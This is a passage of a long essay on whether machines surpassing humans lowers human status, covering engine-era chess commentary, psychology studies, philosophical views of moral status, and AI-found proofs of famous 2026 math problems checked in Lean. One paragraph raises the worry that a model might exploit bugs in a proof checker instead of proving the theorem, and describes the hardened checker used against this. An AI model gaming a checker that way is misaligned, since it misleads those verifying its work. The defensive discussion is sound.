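Commentators in 2013 worked without engines, to give viewers a human perspective. But anyone watching at home with a computer could see when they were wrong. From 2014, broadcasts displayed a bar showing how strongly an engine favoured one side, but not the move it recommended. Commentators now usually start from the bar and take back a judgement if the bar moves against it. The official broadcast of the 2026 match adds a move predictor and estimates of each player's winning chances, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary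 meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026).

Players' vocabulary has changed too, and they now speak of a game's "accuracy", meaning how closely its moves match those the engine rates highest. Some define a mistake as a small drop in the engine's evaluation and a blunder as a large one. Commentators may call a move that the engine rates poorly good "practically speaking", a phrase that Anicker found 24 times. He concludes that humans have given up all authority over the quality of moves.

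The phrase counts are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Twenty-four uses in 271 hours is about one every eleven hours, and chess players were talking about "practical chances" long before engines were any good. The bar and the idea of accuracy are better evidence, because they affect nearly every broadcast.

People have given engines authority over which move is best, but results still determine who is the best player. Someone who wins with an inferior move that confuses the opponent gets the full point. Deferring to engines is reasonable in chess because anyone who doubts an engine's judgement can test it by playing against the engine, and will lose. People might defer just as readily in fields without such a test, where they would have much less reason to.

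Kasparov's lesson about teams of humans and machines has not held up well. In 2019 Wilkenfeld still reported that such teams were stronger than any computer alone. But during the 2024 broadcast, a former challenger for the world title said he was no longer sure he could contribute anything. Ten years earlier, he said, he would have been "absolutely not afraid" to face a supercomputer with only a laptop and his own knowledge. If he is right, the partnership Kasparov recommended was temporary in chess, and it may be temporary in translation or medicine too.

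### What machines do to people's view of people

While Anicker studied experts in one game, Santoro and Monin, whose experiment with articles about AI and trees was described earlier, asked whether advances in AI change how people in general see humanity. They got the idea when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. They noticed that people discussing it seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do.

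*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) lists the twenty traits the researchers used. Humans share ten of them with AI, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. In a first survey, 200 people rated humans as more capable than AI on all twenty, but only slightly more capable on the shared ones.

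The researchers then ran four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, according to their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Reading about AI made distinctively human traits seem more essential to being human but, to the researchers' surprise, did not make the traits shared with AI seem less essential. People apparently did not dismiss logic because machines were good at it, whereas Hofstadter had decided that chess never mattered.

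This research took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar. Some traits that seemed distinctively human then, such as humour, may no longer seem so to someone who talks to a chatbot every day. If so, people who rely on these traits to set humans apart may have to revise their list again.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found a more worrying effect. In their first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance rated it as having more of a mind (3.29 against 2.81 on a seven-point scale). They then gave more support to three proposals that would make employees' lives worse (3.04 against 2.64): replacing factory workers' meals with shakes, housing workers in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking their movements with wristbands.

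The researchers think that when a machine seems to have feelings, people start to put machines and humans in the same category, but still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person. Their view of people in general then shifts a little towards the machine, so they see people as less human than before. Feeling threatened doesn't seem to explain this change, because the two groups hardly differed in how advanced they thought the robot was or in how much they wanted power.

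A second experiment, with 451 people, tested what happens when the machine is clearly unlike a human. Half of them read that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. Everyone then rated people in general on a scale where a higher number means seeing them as less human:

| | Dancing robot | Parkour robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary robot | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| Robot with superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

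With superhuman vision, the effect reversed, and those who saw the robot dance thought of people as more human. The robot's eyesight was superhuman but its intelligence was not, so this result may not apply to machines that are more intelligent than people. In a third experiment, which is closer to the case of AlphaZero, a machine with high cognitive ability alone seemed to have less of a mind, and this weakened the harmful effect. So a chess program, which nobody expects to have feelings, probably threatens people's view of humanity less than a friendly chatbot of average ability does.

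The differences are small, about a third to half a point, and average support for the proposals stayed below the middle of the scale. But the results are compatible with Santoro and Monin's. People might consider warmth more essential to being human yet see less of it in the waiter who serves them. In that case, the change in how people treat others would be more serious than the change in what they consider essential to being human.

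### Why people watch the weaker players

Stockfish plays better chess than Gukesh and Sindarov and is available for free at any hour, but people still prefer to watch the humans. Stafford argues that this is because performance doesn't give the game its meaning. Spectators value the effort that champions put into improving, and want to know which person will win. Anicker similarly argues that viewers care about the players' moves because they can see that the players care. An engine has no stake in the result except the one people attribute to it.

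Better machines may make human chess more exciting. A viewer who barely knows the rules can see the computer's evaluation bar jump and realize that the champion has just thrown away a win, possibly before the champion does. Steinar Gunderson, a programmer who built a popular website for following Carlsen's games, told Wilkenfeld that the drama would not be the same without computer analysis.

This explanation fits spectators better than it does Lee Sedol. Professional Go had been both a contest and a search for better moves. The contest survived because it needs human players. The search was valuable for its results, so people had less reason to leave it to humans once a program could do it better.

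Anicker makes the same distinction between kinds of work. In radiology, an accurate diagnosis matters most, and few patients would accept a worse one so that a human could take part. He expects people to keep a central place in activities where they value human involvement for its own sake, such as sport, art, religion and friendship, and to find this much harder where others mainly want the result. Stafford, who is more optimistic, points out that people still pay for live music even though recordings are available. But when films began to have soundtracks, cinemas dismissed their orchestras because most of the audience had come for the film.

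Some work may also be protected for a while because its quality is hard to measure. Anyone can see from the results that engines play better chess, but it is harder to show that a program is a better journalist. Anicker expects change to be slower in such fields because people can emphasise what machines do badly and redefine the work around what humans contribute.

Many jobs include both kinds of work. A patient may want a machine to read the scan and a person to explain what it means. A hospital that followed this preference would still employ doctors, but it might need fewer to read scans. A radiologist who loved finding what others had missed could then be in much the same position as Lee.

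## 2008–2025: Would greater intelligence bring higher moral status?

When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he lost a role that mattered to him, but nobody concluded that his life counted for less. Most people separate skill from moral status without thinking about it. The first premise of the argument is that human status rests on being the most intelligent. If this means moral status, the premise can be true only if skill and moral status are connected.

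Some writers do connect intelligence with moral status. Al-Rodhan, in *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity*, a 2026 article for Global Policy, treated dignity as "linked to intelligence and agency, not biology alone". He didn't claim that dignity rises with intelligence, but anyone who bases dignity on intelligence has to explain why it doesn't. He also worried that giving full moral status to machines without vulnerability or accountability might undermine human dignity.

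### What might give a being moral status

One common view is that moral status depends on the capacity to feel. The philosopher Peter Singer holds that similar interests count equally, so a pig's pain matters as much as an equally bad pain in a human. Douglas, in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status*, discusses a related model that the philosopher David DeGrazia tentatively defends. On that model, all sentient beings have equal moral status, though we may owe some of them more. Intelligence then matters only indirectly. A clever patient may suffer more because she dreads tomorrow's operation, or less because she knows the pain will stop. A machine that felt nothing would have no moral status, however intelligent it was.

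Kant's followers base moral status on rational agency instead. Allen Buchanan, a philosopher who has written about human enhancement, describes this as the capacity to hold others accountable and be held accountable, by giving reasons and responding to them. A more intelligent machine might acquire this capacity. Language models are a harder case than AlphaZero, since they give reasons and revise their answers when someone objects. But a model that apologizes is not obviously answering for what it did.

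Many people think being human is enough for full moral status. On that view greater intelligence would change nothing, because a machine can't become human by getting cleverer. Singer objects that shared biology is morally irrelevant. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, McMahan (2009) points out that many people accept abortion or the use of embryos, so they don't believe that being human is enough to make a living thing inviolable. He also finds it odd that we might need a biologist to tell us a being's moral status.

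Moral status might instead depend on relationships. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay uses a relational view of humanity to defend the equal worth of people with severe cognitive disabilities, while McMahan focuses on each individual's mental capacities. According to *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive Disability Ethics and Policies*, both positions are really justified by deeply held convictions about who belongs among moral equals. On a simple version of the relational view, a care robot that had lived with a family for ten years might count for more than a brilliant program on a distant server. But relationships can't be the only basis for status, because a child's love for a stuffed rabbit doesn't give the rabbit any interests.

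Finally, religious believers may hold that humans have a dignity that comes from God. AlphaZero is a good test of all these accounts, because it far exceeds every human at chess and almost no account gives it any moral status:

| Basis of moral status | What AlphaZero lacks | What greater intelligence would change |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to feel | Pleasure and pain | Nothing, unless feeling came with it |
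| Rational agency | The ability to give reasons and answer to them | It might supply this ability |
| Species membership | Human biology | Nothing |
| Relationships | A place in a family or community | Little, though a sociable machine might gain a place |
| Dignity from God | Creation in God's image | Nothing |

The exception involves preferences. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that we can attribute preferences to a system simply because doing so is a convenient way to explain its goal-directed behaviour. In that sense AlphaZero prefers winning to losing, and someone who thinks that satisfying any preference benefits its owner could conclude that AlphaZero has a little moral status. By the same reasoning, even a thermostat might have some. Some philosophers require more, such as endorsing the preference or having feelings about it.

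Even on the loosest account, AlphaZero's strength would make no difference to its moral status, because a chess program that loses to beginners also chooses the moves it rates best and so has the same preference for winning.

### Dignity that does not depend on ability

In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. According to the note, a person's worth depends on inherent dignity, not on skills, achievements or success, and people have this dignity because God created them in his image. Unborn children, unconscious patients and suffering old people keep it even though they can't exercise their abilities. If that is right, no machine can reduce human dignity by outperforming people.

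Someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to accept this foundation. *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, describes how Singer and McMahan argued this point at a conference that year. Most people agree that killing a human is worse than killing a squirrel. If a soul or "divine spark" doesn't explain the difference, it is hard to see what does, other than cognitive capacity.

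Many people without religious beliefs are still convinced that all humans are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* reports disagreement about how much such a conviction proves. McMahan thinks even firm convictions need scrutiny, especially when they conflict with other convictions, and Singer gives them no special authority. It would be rash to abandon belief in human equality just because nobody has found a fully convincing argument for it, but that belief alone doesn't tell us what to think about machines.

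The Vatican's position may also be inconsistent. It holds that AI cannot think, and that a human is truly a moral agent while a machine is not. If human dignity doesn't depend on ability, it doesn't need these claims. If they are reasons for denying dignity to machines, the same reasons seem to apply to an unconscious patient. The Vatican could reply that the patient still has a rational nature, whether or not she can use it. It would then have to explain why the nature of her kind matters more than what she herself can do, as would people who rely on species membership.

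### A threshold or a scale

Feeling and reasoning both come in degrees, so anyone who bases moral status on them has to decide whether having more of either means having higher status.

Buchanan thinks greater intelligence would not bring higher moral status. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, explains Buchanan's view as a threshold: every being with enough practical reason to be a person has the same status, however well it reasons. The right to vote is similar, since a 90-year-old citizen has no more votes than an 18-year-old. Buchanan argues that greatly increasing a person's ability to reason would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being" with a higher status. On this view, as on Kant's, a superintelligent machine that could take part in mutual accountability would be our equal.

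Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that the features that give a being moral status come in degrees, and that we should expect beings with more of them to count for more unless there is some special explanation why they don't. Suppose a dog has a fifth of a person's status. Sparing one person a headache would then be as important as sparing five dogs equally bad headaches. If a machine had five times a person's status, sparing it a headache would be as important as sparing five people equally bad ones. Kagan accepts that such "superior beings" are possible, and finds the thought humbling but not unacceptable.

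*Intuition and Kagan's Hierarchicalism* (Ouyang, 2024) explains Kagan's main argument for hierarchy, which concerns fairness. Most animals are much worse off than most people. If they had equal status, ordinary principles of fair distribution would require us to spend most of our resources on them, which Kagan considers absurd. Ouyang suspects that this reaction is a bias of the powerful. An ancient Chinese emperor would also have found it absurd to give most of his wealth to ordinary people. The same bias might one day work against humans, if much more capable machines found it absurd to spend their resources on us.

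### What each view has trouble explaining

The graded view threatens equality among humans. Adults differ in memory, self-control and reasoning, so on Kagan's view they should differ slightly in moral status. He also accepts that people with the most severe cognitive impairments have a lower status, though he thinks that the fact that they could have been persons raises it somewhat.

Kagan gives two reasons for treating ordinary adults as equal in status. First, the differences between them are tiny compared with the gap between a fly and a person, so in practice we can ignore them. Second, moral rules have to be simple enough for people to use. Elmore, reviewing Kagan's work, describes the result as a series of at most about six levels of status, with all normal adults on the same level. Ouyang finds neither reason adequate, because most people believe that adults really are equal, not just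 that it is convenient to treat them so. The second reason also depends on human limitations, so a machine that could measure small differences accurately might not need such coarse levels.

The threshold view avoids ranking people, but its defenders have to explain why the line falls where it does. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) frames the problem in terms of small differences in reasoning. Some degree of reasoning is just enough to make a being a person, and a very slightly lower degree is not, yet so small a difference doesn't seem to justify such a large change in how we may treat the being.

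Buchanan answers that the boundary may be fuzzy but still have clear cases on either side. For example, a voting age of three is plainly too low and thirty plainly too high, even though nobody can prove that eighteen is exactly right. But a fuzzy area has edges too, and the same question arises there. Some arbitrariness is tolerable in deciding when someone may vote, but it is much harder to accept in deciding whether we may kill a being for its organs.

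*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* proposes that crossing the threshold should make only a moderate difference, and that large differences in status should come from a being's distance from it. The paper concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that persons rank far above animals. If large differences in capacity matter below the threshold, it is hard to explain why they stop mattering above it. The paper rejects human superiority over animals. Someone who instead rejected equality among persons would have no principled reason to deny that a far more capable machine ranks above humans.

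### Enhanced humans

Philosophers asked these questions about people with technologically enhanced minds before they asked them about AI. McMahan imagined "supra-persons", whose psychological capacities exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals. He asked readers to suppose that we may kill one innocent person only if this is the only way to save about a thousand others from murder. He thought it not implausible that saving 900 supra-persons might be enough to justify killing one ordinary person. Killing one supra-person might be wrong unless it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

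McMahan didn't base these numbers on intelligence alone, because he also supposed that supra-persons live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. He suspected, like Buchanan, that merely having more of our present capacities would not bring higher status. But he thought enhancement might produce a new capacity, as evolution produced self-consciousness from simpler abilities in animals. For example, supra-persons might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from their own point of view, which might serve them better than empathy in moral decisions. McMahan admitted that such speculations prove nothing, but he thought a single threshold, with all humans above it and all animals below it, was "too congenial to be true".

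Agar adopts Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds for moral status. Above a strong threshold, no improvement raises moral status. Above a weak one, moderate improvements make no difference, but very large ones might. Agar compares weak thresholds to levels at a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal, but one who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. With a weak threshold, all humans could therefore have equal moral status even if a much more capable being ranked above them.

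Agar argues that a level of moral status above ours probably exists, because we already know of three levels: rocks with no moral status, animals that can feel, and persons. He thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us, given how far reasoning could improve beyond ours. This argument is weak because three levels are little evidence for a fourth, particularly when the first amounts to having no status at all.

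Buchanan had asked what would qualify a being for the higher level. Agar replied that we probably couldn't understand the answer, since a being that fully understood the required reasoning would already be capable of it. He thinks we should defer to sincere beings with better minds, as people who are moderately good at mathematics defer to experts. But those beings would be judging their own case, and they could be sincere but wrong, as Ouyang's emperor may have been.

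Agar concluded that we should avoid creating such beings, because they might be entitled to treat us as we treat laboratory monkeys. Medical researchers harm monkeys to develop treatments for people, and sick monkeys don't then get those treatments ahead of human patients. Douglas suggested to him that a small difference in status might matter only in extreme emergencies. Agar replied that the gaps between the known levels of status are large, so the next gap probably would be too. On his argument, we could be much worse off even if these beings treated us exactly as morality allowed.

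### Three routes to higher status

The philosopher Schwitzgebel, in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, describes three ways in which a being might come to matter more than a human.

A superhuman being might have far more of something that already matters, such as happiness or rationality. Schwitzgebel sees a good egalitarian reply. We don't give extra moral weight to people who feel joy and misery more intensely or are more rational. Perhaps full moral status requires only a certain level of these qualities, and superhumans would merely be further above it. To get around this reply, a being would need so much more of the quality that it differed in kind, or so much more at stake that its interests outweighed ours despite its equal formal status.

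A machine more intelligent than humans might have a capacity that we can't conceive of, as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency. Suppose turtles matter somewhat because they can feel, and humans matter more because they can also follow ethical norms. Some third quality, unknown to us, might then raise a being above humans. People who think that only one quality gives moral status can reject this possibility if they have identified the right one, but those who think that several do have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all. Still, the possibility alone doesn't help us identify which machines, if any, have the extra quality, and higher scores on intelligence tests wouldn't show it.

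The last route involves beings we can't count one by one. An AI person might split into a hundred copies and later merge back together. If every person counts equally, it is unclear whether this being should count once, a hundred times or somewhere in between. Schwitzgebel thinks we might treat it as one person for some purposes and give it more weight for others. Intelligence hardly matters on this route, since a fairly unintelligent machine could also be copied.

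One reader replied under the post that people kill or confine animals that threaten them, however strong, and may do the same to dangerous machines, however intelligent. This may be a good argument about self-defence, but it doesn't settle moral status, because we may also defend ourselves against our equals. Another reader objected to any ranking, writing of the dignity that comes from God, "One cannot grade what is given". But a giver can give unequally, as parents sometimes do in their wills, so believers in equal dignity must also claim that God gave everyone the same.

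### Equal status with much stronger claims

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have very strong claims on resources even if their moral status were no higher than ours. They distinguish a super-patient, which has superhuman moral status, from a super-beneficiary, which is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Super-patients are controversial, so most of the argument concerns super-beneficiaries.

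They describe nine ways in which digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. Such minds might need fewer resources to stay alive, think thousands of times faster, feel much more pleasure, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Suppose the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. The same energy would then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life. The argument requires these minds to have experiences or interests of their own, but they wouldn't have to be more intelligent than humans.

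Ordinary egalitarian principles could then cause trouble. Imagine a community of 1,000 people that pays everyone a basic income of $2,000 a month from a fund of $2 million. If 999,000 digital minds joined with an equal claim to the fund, each payment would fall to $2, which might be enough to run a digital mind but not to feed a person. In an election, the digital minds would have 99.9% of the votes.

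*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom's argument confuses outweighing us by number with outweighing us as individuals. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but the first advantage they list is that digital minds could reproduce quickly and outnumber us. A city of a million people has a stronger claim to a water supply than a village does, but nobody in the city counts for more than a villager. The objection is correct, but the villagers would still go without if there were only enough water for one place.

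Humans might claim a right to favour their own species or community, as governments favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify racial oppression. They also discuss the principle that two beings with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Favouring one's community wouldn't exclude every machine either, since people may have closer ties to a digital colleague than to strangers on the other side of the world. Another approach is to divide resources according to bargaining power, but they think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right". Dividing resources this way would also stop protecting humans if machines became more powerful.

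Limits on reproduction are easier to defend. If humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would surely restrict the practice. Someone who copied himself before an election might have to share his one vote with the copies. Rules like these need not discriminate against digital minds, since we would apply the same rules to humans with the same abilities.

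Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would lose almost nothing by accepting it. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create enormous wealth, so humans might do very well too. If total wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times today's total.

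The agreement would be hard to maintain when one side is far more numerous and capable. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold it. But if these minds are our moral equals, designing them to accept our privileges looks uncomfortably like genetically engineering children to agree with their parents.

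## 2025–2026: Machines ahead of specialists outside games

The argument also needs its second premise, that machines surpass humans in intelligence. AlphaZero was weak support for this premise because it could only play board games. The evidence is now much stronger. In the second half of 2026, AI models settled several problems that the best mathematicians had worked on for decades, and in one case for more than 150 years.

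### A proof checker in place of the rules

AlphaZero could train itself because the rules of chess determined who had won. Mathematics had no such automatic check when people wrote proofs only in ordinary language, because another person had to read and judge each one. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs automatically and accepts one only if every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and earlier results.

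DeepMind used Lean to bring AlphaZero's method to mathematics. Its program AlphaProof, which it presented in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2025, treats a proof as a game for one player:

| Chess | Proof in Lean |
|---|---|
| Position | The statements that still need a proof |
| Legal move | A step that Lean accepts |
| Win | No statements left |

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even. The starting position is the statement "2m + 2n is twice a whole number". A good first move is to name m + n as that whole number, which leaves "2m + 2n = 2(m + n)" to prove. Simple algebra proves this and ends the game. In AlphaProof, a neural network suggests steps and estimates how much of the proof is left, while a tree search tries the steps out. The network then learns from the proofs the search finds.

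Proofs are harder than chess in two ways. A chess player chooses among about 30 moves, but a mathematician can bring in any number or formula at any point. Proving a theorem also involves no opponent. Self-play always gave AlphaZero an opponent of its own strength, but theorems don't get harder as the program improves. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Many translations were inaccurate, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them. For the hardest problems, it also practised on variations of the problem itself.

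At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The programs had some advantages over the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof, which took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get nine hours in total.

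Olympiad problems have known answers, and progress on open problems was modest at first. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have obtained any one of these results with a few months' work. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that by May 2026, an agent that used language models to propose proofs and Lean to check them had solved nine open problems posed by Paul Erdős.

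After that, general language models produced most of the famous results. Like AlphaProof, they use the proof checker, but they can also read papers and discuss problems with mathematicians. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced new results in fields from coding theory to quantum complexity, and put the computing cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000. In September an OpenAI model showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of how fluids move, can break down. This was the second solution to one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

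### The Riemann hypothesis

A third came in November. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Riemann in 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. A standard formula, based on the idea that a number near x has about a 1 in ln x chance of being prime, overestimates this by about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that the error in the count of primes below x never gets much larger than the square root of x. For a trillion, the error would be below about 1.1 million, or 0.003% of the total.

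Riemann linked these errors to the zeta function, which starts as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers, where this sum no longer works. Some of the function's zeros are easy to find. Each of the others adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows like x raised to the zero's real part. According to the hypothesis, that real part is always ½. A zero with real part 0.6 would produce a wave that grows like x^0.6, and at a trillion x^0.6 is already sixteen times as large as the square root. Computers had located trillions of zeros without finding an exception, but there are infinitely many.

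In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but had raised the proportion of zeros known to obey it. Three months later Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days. There is no paper, and Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. He called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

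Nobody had to read the code to find out whether the proof was right. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it within a day, after checking four things:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had examined. A flawless proof of the wrong statement would be useless.
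2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same raw proof.
3. **The match.** Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. **The logic.** Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted every step. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so hidden code could not interfere with them.

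The last check matters more when an AI has written the proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people wondered whether a model might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen a model do so unless someone asked it to. Still, he wrote a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and the community used it on Alpöge's code. Someone who distrusts the result would have to believe that all these programs made compatible mistakes.

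Human proofs rarely get such a test. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

### Two counterexamples in December

On 2 December Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. When a globe turns, for example, its axis stays in place, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved operator on an infinite-dimensional space called Hilbert space must leave some smaller part in place like this. Claude constructed one that doesn't. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed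 counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof separately, and three checkers passed it. The audit also confirmed that the proof is about Hilbert space, since people had already found counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces.

Two days later OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Topologists treat two shapes as the same if one can be turned into the other continuously, without tearing. A stricter comparison requires the change to be smooth in both directions, with no creases or other sharp features. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which is smooth, although its inverse becomes vertical at zero. The conjecture held that any smooth four-dimensional space that matches the sphere under the looser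 comparison also matches it under the stricter one. OpenAI's model found a space that matches only under the looser one, and Lean confirmed it. OpenAI's papers also construct infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof does not cover.

### What the results say about machine intelligence

The best specialists in the world had tried and failed to solve these problems, so AI has surpassed them in this kind of work. The objection from narrowness is much weaker here than it was for AlphaZero. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

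People contributed to some of these results, but how much they contributed seems to vary a lot. Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through months of repeated attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so one could say that a human and a machine proved it together and that neither has surpassed the other. Torres reports that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. In chess, humans and machines also worked as teams until the human partner stopped adding anything.

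The models also used human ideas. One of OpenAI's two routes to the exotic sphere relies on "lasagna modules", a tool the mathematician Kim Morrison developed with two colleagues. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted and invited others to have their AIs write a Lean proof for that route. Human mathematicians depend on their predecessors in the same way, so this dependence doesn't count against the machines' intelligence. But it is a reason not to treat the result as proof that human mathematics was worthless, as Yudkowsky had concluded about human Go.

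A better reason for caution is that mathematics still resembles a game, because a proof checker can immediately verify whether a model has succeeded. Nobody can do that for a peace treaty or a novel. These results therefore support the second premise well beyond board games, but they are weaker evidence about work that can't be checked this way.

### Solving without understanding

In September, a week after the Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that he and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, had signed. The signatories agreed that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argued that companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks. Solving a problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students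 could learn it from a textbook. The signatories wrote that this understanding is the real goal and that solving problems is only a "tool and proxy" for it. They feared that companies would produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone could absorb them.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months later is almost exactly what they had described. It is also much closer than AlphaZero was to the machine Strogatz imagined, whose answers people could check but not explain. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas from the code.

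Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind wrote one of the two critical replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that the meaning of "understanding" changes. Mathematicians constantly rely on theorems they have never fully understood, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He compared famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which was once a great scientific challenge but is now done by satellite receivers, a change nobody regrets.

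The comparison with longitude works only if mathematicians, like sailors, want the answer mainly to use it. Many of them want to know why it is true, so an answer without an explanation would not satisfy them. Nguyen's example of finite groups is better, but at least one author understood each part of that proof, whereas a proof that exists only as code can begin with nobody who understands any part of it.

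The other reply came from M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that universities have long hired and promoted people by counting their papers. He found it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. This is a fair criticism of the profession, but it doesn't answer the declaration, because rewarding output can do more damage once machines can produce it too.

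Mathematicians can also come to understand a proof after a machine has produced it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported in October that experts had worked through an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Grandmasters similarly came to understand AlphaZero's moves by studying them afterwards. Future models may also get better at explaining, and could then supply an explanation with the proof. Mathematicians would then lose the role of finding explanations too, though they would still enjoy having them.

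Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, did not sign. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalled trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He wrote down cubes, took the differences between neighbours, and then the differences between those:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes | 1 | 8 | 27 | 64 | 125 |
| First differences | 7 | 19 | 37 | 61 | |
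| Second differences | 12 | 18 | 24 | | |
| Third differences | 6 | 6 | | | |

The last row is always 3 × 2 × 1, and he found that the same pattern holds for higher powers. He didn't prove anything about Fermat's Last Theorem, but he learned a lot from trying. He didn't know that Leonhard Euler had settled the same case two centuries earlier, so Euler's work took nothing away from the experience. A child today could ask a chatbot for the answer before starting. The worth of this kind of achievement may depend more on whether people still try a problem first than on whether machines can solve it.

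### Who gets the credit

By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). There is no consensus on whom to credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs its papers with the company's name, while Anthropic names Claude as the author. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge for the Riemann hypothesis.

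Authorship credits whoever did the work and identifies someone who will answer for mistakes. Lean has made the second function partly unnecessary, since nobody needs to vouch for a proof it has checked. But Lean can't detect whether a model took an idea from a paper without citing it, which the Fields Medallists complain about in their declaration. Only a person or a company can usefully answer such a complaint, so the Leiden rule makes sense as a rule about responsibility, though it may be wrong as a description of who found the proof. Leaving Claude's name off a paper would not make finding such proofs a distinctively human ability again.

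### How to tell whether AI is speeding up AI research

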